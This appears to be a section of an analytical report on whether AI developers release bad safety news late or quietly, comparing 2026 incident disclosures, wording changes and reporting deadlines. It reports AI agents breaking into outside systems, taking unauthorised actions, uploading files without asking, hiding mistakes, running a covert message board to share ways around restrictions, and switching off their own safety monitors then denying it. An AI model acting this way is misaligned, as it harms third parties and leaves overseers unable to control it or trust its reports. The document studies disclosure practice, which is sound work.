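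To measure how often system cards bury bad news, a researcher would need a list of bad findings that didn't come from the developers' summaries. Outside testers could help provide one, much as analysts gave Bushee and colleagues a benchmark for managers' language. The partner that saw Mythos 5.1 read files outside its sandbox would have known about the incident even if Anthropic had never mentioned it. A researcher could ask such testers for their most serious findings before reading any cards, then count how many each developer put in its summary, how many it reported only in the body and how many it didn't publish.

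## Whether AI developers release bad safety news quietly or late

A model's launch date largely determines when its system card comes out. But when a model misbehaves between launches, its developer can choose when and where to tell the public, and often whether to tell them at all. Developers faced that choice repeatedly in 2026. The table lists eight disclosures. Dates are in 2026 unless another year is given.

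| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Published | Channel | Made public by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | 11–13 July | 20 July | Tuesday 21 July | Company post | Hugging Face (the attack), then OpenAI (its agents' role) |
| Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during tests | April onwards | 24 July | Thursday 30 July | Company post | Anthropic |
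| Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a British government test | Unclear | Unclear | Tuesday 4 August | Institute's report | UK AI Security Institute |
| OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a message board | May onwards | Weeks before publication | Friday 4 September | News report | Reuters and outside researchers |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another system during a test | January | August | Wednesday 9 September | Company post | Anthropic |
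| OpenAI models hid mistakes, uploaded files or broke other rules in six cases | October 2025 onwards | Unclear | Wednesday 16 September | Company post | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents probed US government websites | Summer | Unclear | Friday 25 September | Company statement | OpenAI |
| Two OpenAI agents weakened or switched off monitoring tools | 3 and 6 October | Unclear | Tuesday 20 October | Company post | OpenAI |

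The list is incomplete. The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* mentions that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported misbehaviour by their models months after it happened. Outsiders also can't list any incidents that developers have kept secret, so any such list makes developers look more open than they are.

### Two Fridays in nine

Developers were the first to publish six of the eight items (counting OpenAI's account of its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack), and one of the six came out on a Friday. A broader count of safety news would add three dates. On Friday 7 August, OpenAI warned that it couldn't rule out that Astra would reach the company's Critical level for hacking ability, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On Tuesday 18 August, OpenAI announced that it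 had paused some training. On Monday 31 August, Anthropic published a follow-up to its July post. Two of the nine dates would then be Fridays, compared with an expected 1.8 if developers published only from Monday to Friday and had no preference among those days.

Two Fridays in nine disclosures can't show that developers ignore the weekday either. If they chose Fridays 40% of the time, twice the rate expected by chance, they would still have two or fewer Fridays in nine about 23% of the time. Detecting a preference that strong with reasonable confidence would take about 35 independent disclosures. These nine come from two companies, and several are about the same incidents. Both Fridays were OpenAI's, but two or more Fridays in its six disclosures would happen by chance about a third of the time.

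OpenAI confirmed the German wiki incident in a post on X on Saturday 5 September, in the middle of the US Labor Day weekend. The timing was the quietest in the record, but OpenAI may not have chosen it. Reuters had published the story on Friday, so OpenAI could have avoided the weekend only by answering within hours or staying silent until Tuesday.

The timing of other announcements is also hard to interpret. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, notes that Anthropic announced an agreement for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate its break-ins. The announcement came one day after the *Financial Times* revealed that Anthropic hadn't given the UK AI Security Institute its latest model to test. Anthropic had written in July that it was already talking to METR about a review, which makes the announcement look less like an attempt to change the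 subject.

### From one day to eleven months

Holding a disclosure from Wednesday to Friday delays it by two days. The delays in the table, counted from the incident, range from about a week to eleven months, so the choice of weekday matters much less.

OpenAI acted fastest on the most serious case. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), it found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack and published the next day. But on 16 July, Hugging Face had already told the public about the attack. OpenAI could still decide when to reveal who was responsible, though Hugging Face might have worked that out first.

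Anthropic had more freedom over whether and when to disclose. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company began searching 141,006 test runs on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure. It found three break-ins by the next day, contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July, four working days after the discovery. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. This is the best evidence in the table against a habit of concealment, because the bad news might never have come out if Anthropic hadn't published it. The earliest break-in dated from April, so nearly all the delay came before the company began its search.

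Late detection also explains most of the delay in disclosing the fourth break-in. Anthropic's automated search in July missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while collecting material for METR, and found that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system in January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic gave only the month of the discovery, so it may have waited anywhere from nine to 39 days to disclose the break-in.

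How quickly one developer publishes can also affect what others find. If OpenAI had waited until September to describe the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic would probably have started its search later, and the organisations that Anthropic's models had broken into would have stayed unaware for longer. Anthropic's security staff would still have seen a weekday release that fewer people read, but not one that OpenAI held back.

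The six cases OpenAI published on 16 September included the longest delay. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that models uploaded material to public file-hosting services in October and January without asking the user. The October case was therefore published eleven months after it happened. Yet OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduces all six as behaviour "observed in the last six months". This may be accurate if OpenAI only noticed the October case in the spring, but most readers would assume that all six cases were recent. *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (The Korea Times, 2026) repeated the six-month figure without the earlier dates.

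Developers sometimes report good news about a model before bad news. Mowshowitz quotes a July post in which OpenAI described unwanted behaviour by an internal model during limited use inside the company. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the same model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI may have already seen the behaviour by then and chosen to publish the good news first, or the delay may have been innocent because the behaviour appeared later or took weeks to understand. A single case can't show which explanation is right, but a researcher could compare how long developers took to report the best and worst results for many models.

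### The incident OpenAI did not disclose

The German wiki is the only case in the table where people with inside knowledge say that a developer knew about an incident and kept it quiet. Outside researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of the non-profit Nightingale, found that agents had written thousands of posts on this little-used site for programmers, sharing answers to tasks and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, which carried the Reuters report, cites two people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it secret while executives dealt with the Hugging Face attack.

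Four people also told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at such activity but had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. A spokesperson said the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so didn't belong in the report on that attack.

OpenAI admitted that it hadn't disclosed the wiki incident, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It said it had treated the incident as another example of misalignment, like others it had already shared, but had handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that the distinction is real, since only the Hugging Face attack had security consequences for someone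 else. But the distinction also let OpenAI decide that outsiders didn't need to know about the wiki incident.

OpenAI had reasoned in a similar way before. SweClockers' *Open AI hackat* summarises a *New York Times* report about a hacker who got into a forum where OpenAI staff discussed the company's models. OpenAI told its staff and board, but not the public or the FBI, because the forum held no customer data. The story came out more than a year later.

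This is stronger evidence of deliberate silence than any count of the weekdays on which bad news was released. It is weaker than Jo Moore's email, because nobody has published a message in which someone at OpenAI gives a reason for staying quiet about the wiki. "Kept it under wraps while dealing with something else" could describe a decision to limit the damage, or an overstretched team that put a lesser problem aside. LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards* reports that OpenAI didn't immediately reply when asked why it had waited.

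Journalists also reported on the silence itself. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, covered the incident three days after Reuters, and the last part of the headline was about OpenAI staying quiet for weeks. A company gains from delaying bad news only if nobody finds out about the delay, or if the public has lost interest by then.

The press was also first to report a case from late October, though it involved human intruders instead of a misbehaving model. TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi* reports that a start-up called Cathedral got into Anthropic's internal network under a programme that rewards outsiders for finding security flaws. The *Washington Post* broke the story hours after Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public. Anthropic confirmed the breach and said it had closed off the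 access the same day. Anyone who read only the filing that morning would have known less about the company's security than the newspaper's readers did later. But there's no sign that Anthropic chose the order, and it is normal not to announce every flaw found through such a programme. The case matters more for the future, because a developer with listed shares has the same reasons to time its bad news as the companies in the earlier studies.

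### Six incidents under one heading

OpenAI published its six cases in one post rather than separately, on the day it launched a framework for reporting such cases, and named the post after the framework. Some news headlines had a similar emphasis. The Korea Times' was about plans for regular reports, and Gulf News' was *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The headlines in Axios and The Indian Express were about the incidents.

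Publishing six pieces of bad news in one post with a framework turns them into a single, partly favourable story. On the other hand, OpenAI had promised a framework eleven days earlier, and examples help readers see what kind of behaviour it covers. Anyone who opened the post could find all six, so OpenAI had at most stressed the good news. It also warned that the cases didn't show how often its models misbehave, which is fair but leaves readers unable to tell whether the six were rare.

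Few people read a company's post directly, so most of the public depends on how carefully journalists read it. In a story about Anthropic's September post, carried by CNA, Reuters reported that the company had notified the affected parties but given no more details. The next day, Muncaster quoted several paragraphs from the post detailing what the model had done. Reuters may have meant only that Anthropic hadn't named the parties. Otherwise, this is a small example of a reporter on a deadline missing something in a long document.

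### "Operational failure" and "recklessness"

In its July post, Anthropic called the three break-ins "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. The models therefore believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they attacked were part of an exercise.

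In September Anthropic withdrew this interpretation and named two problems with the models themselves. They showed "biased reasoning", which meant explaining away evidence that the internet was real, and "recklessness", which meant being willing to keep working on a task even when it could cause harm. Anthropic also wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed", since it had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It said it had rushed the first analysis because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

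Some of the change came from new tests, whose results nobody could have known from reading the transcript in July. Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript after editing it to make the internet look more real. The model mentioned possible harm more often, but mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the incident, without the rest of the transcript, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

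The reruns also undermined a result that Anthropic had offered in July as grounds for cautious optimism. It had stressed that its newest model, an internal research model, stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When Anthropic reran the transcript, the model usually kept attacking, and the company now thinks the original outcome may have been luck.

But Anthropic already had some of the evidence in July, and published it. The July post describes how Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was a real system, but never stopped because of it. Mythos 5 first reasoned that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. These facts fit "recklessness" better than "operational failure". So the label changed partly because of a longer investigation, but the original label was also more favourable than the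 facts published with it justified.

That doesn't make it deliberate. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that no sharp line separates operational failures from alignment failures, called for more testing, and wrote that Mythos 5's behaviour fell short of what the company wanted. When Anthropic changed its mind, it said so near the start of the September post. A company hoping to avoid attention would have used the new words without mentioning the old ones. Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, called the post one of the more uncomfortable self-assessments by a major AI lab that year.

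A developer choosing between two honest interpretations may still lean towards the more flattering one. The main corrections to the documents on Astra, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.5 also made the developers' claims less flattering, which brings the number of such cases to four. That is a small sample, and people are more likely to notice a correction that makes a company look worse. A fairer test would look at every incident post that a developer later revised and count how often the revision made the developer look worse. If the first drafts were merely hasty, about half the revisions should make the developer look better.

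Small changes in wording continued after July. In early September, before the longer post, TechSpot reported that Anthropic had identified "motivated reasoning" in its models. On 9 September, Anthropic called it "biased reasoning". "Motivated" suggests that the model wanted to reach a particular conclusion, whereas "biased" could describe an honest mistake. Few readers would notice the change, though Anthropic may have had a good reason for it, because its evidence about the model's internal state was weak.

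### Late and missing system cards

In 2025 developers sometimes released models before publishing safety documents, or without publishing them at all. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a model card about three weeks later. Google explained that the first release was experimental. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card, and told the news site TechCrunch that the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. Each company based its exception on a category it had defined itself.

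These two cases are more than a year old, and the law has since changed. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish a report by the day they release a new frontier model. OpenAI and Anthropic both published cards with their September models. A developer can still argue that a model isn't new enough or capable enough to count, as OpenAI did in 2025.

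The law leaves a gap for models that a developer never releases. The research model in Anthropic's July post had no system card because the company didn't plan to release it. The model behind OpenAI's Erdős result was also internal, and several of OpenAI's six cases involved unreleased models. For such models, an incident report may be the only safety document the public sees, so its date and wording matter more.

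### A change that one reader found by accident

Developers also write the rules for which results count as dangerous. In late May, Mowshowitz learned from the 244-page system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had issued version 3.3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Even he hadn't noticed the new version anywhere else.

According to Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.8*, the old threshold for new biological and chemical weapons was whether a model could significantly help people who wanted to make them. Under version 3.3, the model has to be able to stand in for scarce, world-leading experts. This is harder to meet, so a model could reach the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic called the change a revision in the policy but a clarification in the system card. Mowshowitz thinks "revision" is correct. If his description of the two versions is accurate, he's right, because a clarification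 explains what a rule already meant, and this change raised the threshold.

Anthropic published the new version and mentioned it in the card, but it labelled the change poorly and didn't announce it prominently. As with Baxter's warning about its pumps, readers had to compare two versions to see the difference. Mowshowitz understood that Opus 4.8 hadn't crossed the old threshold, so the change probably didn't alter the verdict on that model, though it may matter for later ones. Anthropic's September judgement that Fable 5.1 couldn't replace rare weapons experts seems to apply the new threshold, and readers who didn't know about version 3.3 couldn't tell that the old one was easier to cross.

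This case rests on a single blogger's account. Policy changes can also get plenty of attention. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Developers could make such changes easier to find by publishing a marked-up comparison with each new version.

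### Reasons for delay, and deadlines

The developers have given several reasons for publishing late. Anthropic said it hadn't found its incidents until it searched for them, and then wanted to contact the victims first. OpenAI told Axios that security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the release of details. (Responsible disclosure means telling the owner of a flawed system before the public, so that attackers can't exploit the flaw first.) OpenAI has also argued that nobody had set a standard for reporting misbehaviour that causes no security breach, and wrote in a statement on X, quoted by Gizmodo, that it was "past time for us to define standards".

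These are good reasons for some delay, but a company could also use any of them as an excuse. A deadline, like those for reporting data breaches, avoids the need to decide whether a company's reason is genuine.

Under the framework OpenAI published on 16 September, any employee can flag a suspected case, and staff who favour disclosure can appeal to senior leaders if overruled. According to Hürriyet Daily News, an incident need not have caused harm to qualify, which removes the main argument for staying silent about the wiki. OpenAI then puts each case on one of three tracks. The table compares these tracks with legal and quasi-legal deadlines, some of which cover only severe incidents.

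| Rule | Deadline | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ready for disclosure | 6 business days | The public |
| OpenAI, minor investigation | 12 business days | The public |
| OpenAI, larger investigation | None fixed | The public |
| EU code of practice, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | EU and national authorities |
| EU code of practice, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | EU and national authorities |
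| California, critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State authorities |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | State authorities |

OpenAI's open-ended track is for complex cases, particularly those that affect outsiders. The Korea Times reports that OpenAI said it would have put the Hugging Face attack on this track. So the framework has no firm deadline for the kind of incident that matters most to people outside the company. The wiki also belonged to someone else, so OpenAI might have put that case on the same track. The company says it may publish a first notice before an investigation ends, but it hasn't promised to.

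The first test of the shorter deadlines came in October. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* describes one agent that switched off safety alerts on 3 October and another that removed its own monitor on 6 October, then denied it. OpenAI published both cases on Tuesday 20 October, the twelfth weekday after the first incident and the tenth after the second. Counting from the incidents, that meets the 12-day limit but not the six-day one. OpenAI admitted that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation for the behaviour, so it had not waited for one before publishing. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI listed no affected outsiders. Without the framework, OpenAI might have treated the cases as internal research findings and left them unpublished, as it had with the wiki.

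Short deadlines can lead developers to publish explanations they haven't tested. Anthropic published its July post within a week and had to withdraw the main interpretation six weeks later. A developer that has to report in six days could describe what happened and leave out its view of why, at least until it has done the experiments.

The legal deadlines limit how long a developer can wait before telling officials, but not before telling everyone else. The Next Web points out that reports under the EU code go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The wiki fits none of the code's categories cleanly, and California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. An official who receives a confidential report can still order a fix, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a model will learn nothing from it.

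Deadlines that start at discovery also don't cover incidents the developer hasn't discovered. Agents left about 18,000 messages on the German wiki before outside researchers worked out what was happening. "You can't disclose what you can't see," Jacob Krell of the consultancy Suzu Labs told Muncaster afterwards. Anthropic's fourth break-in took place in January, and even a 24-hour deadline wouldn't have forced its disclosure before August.
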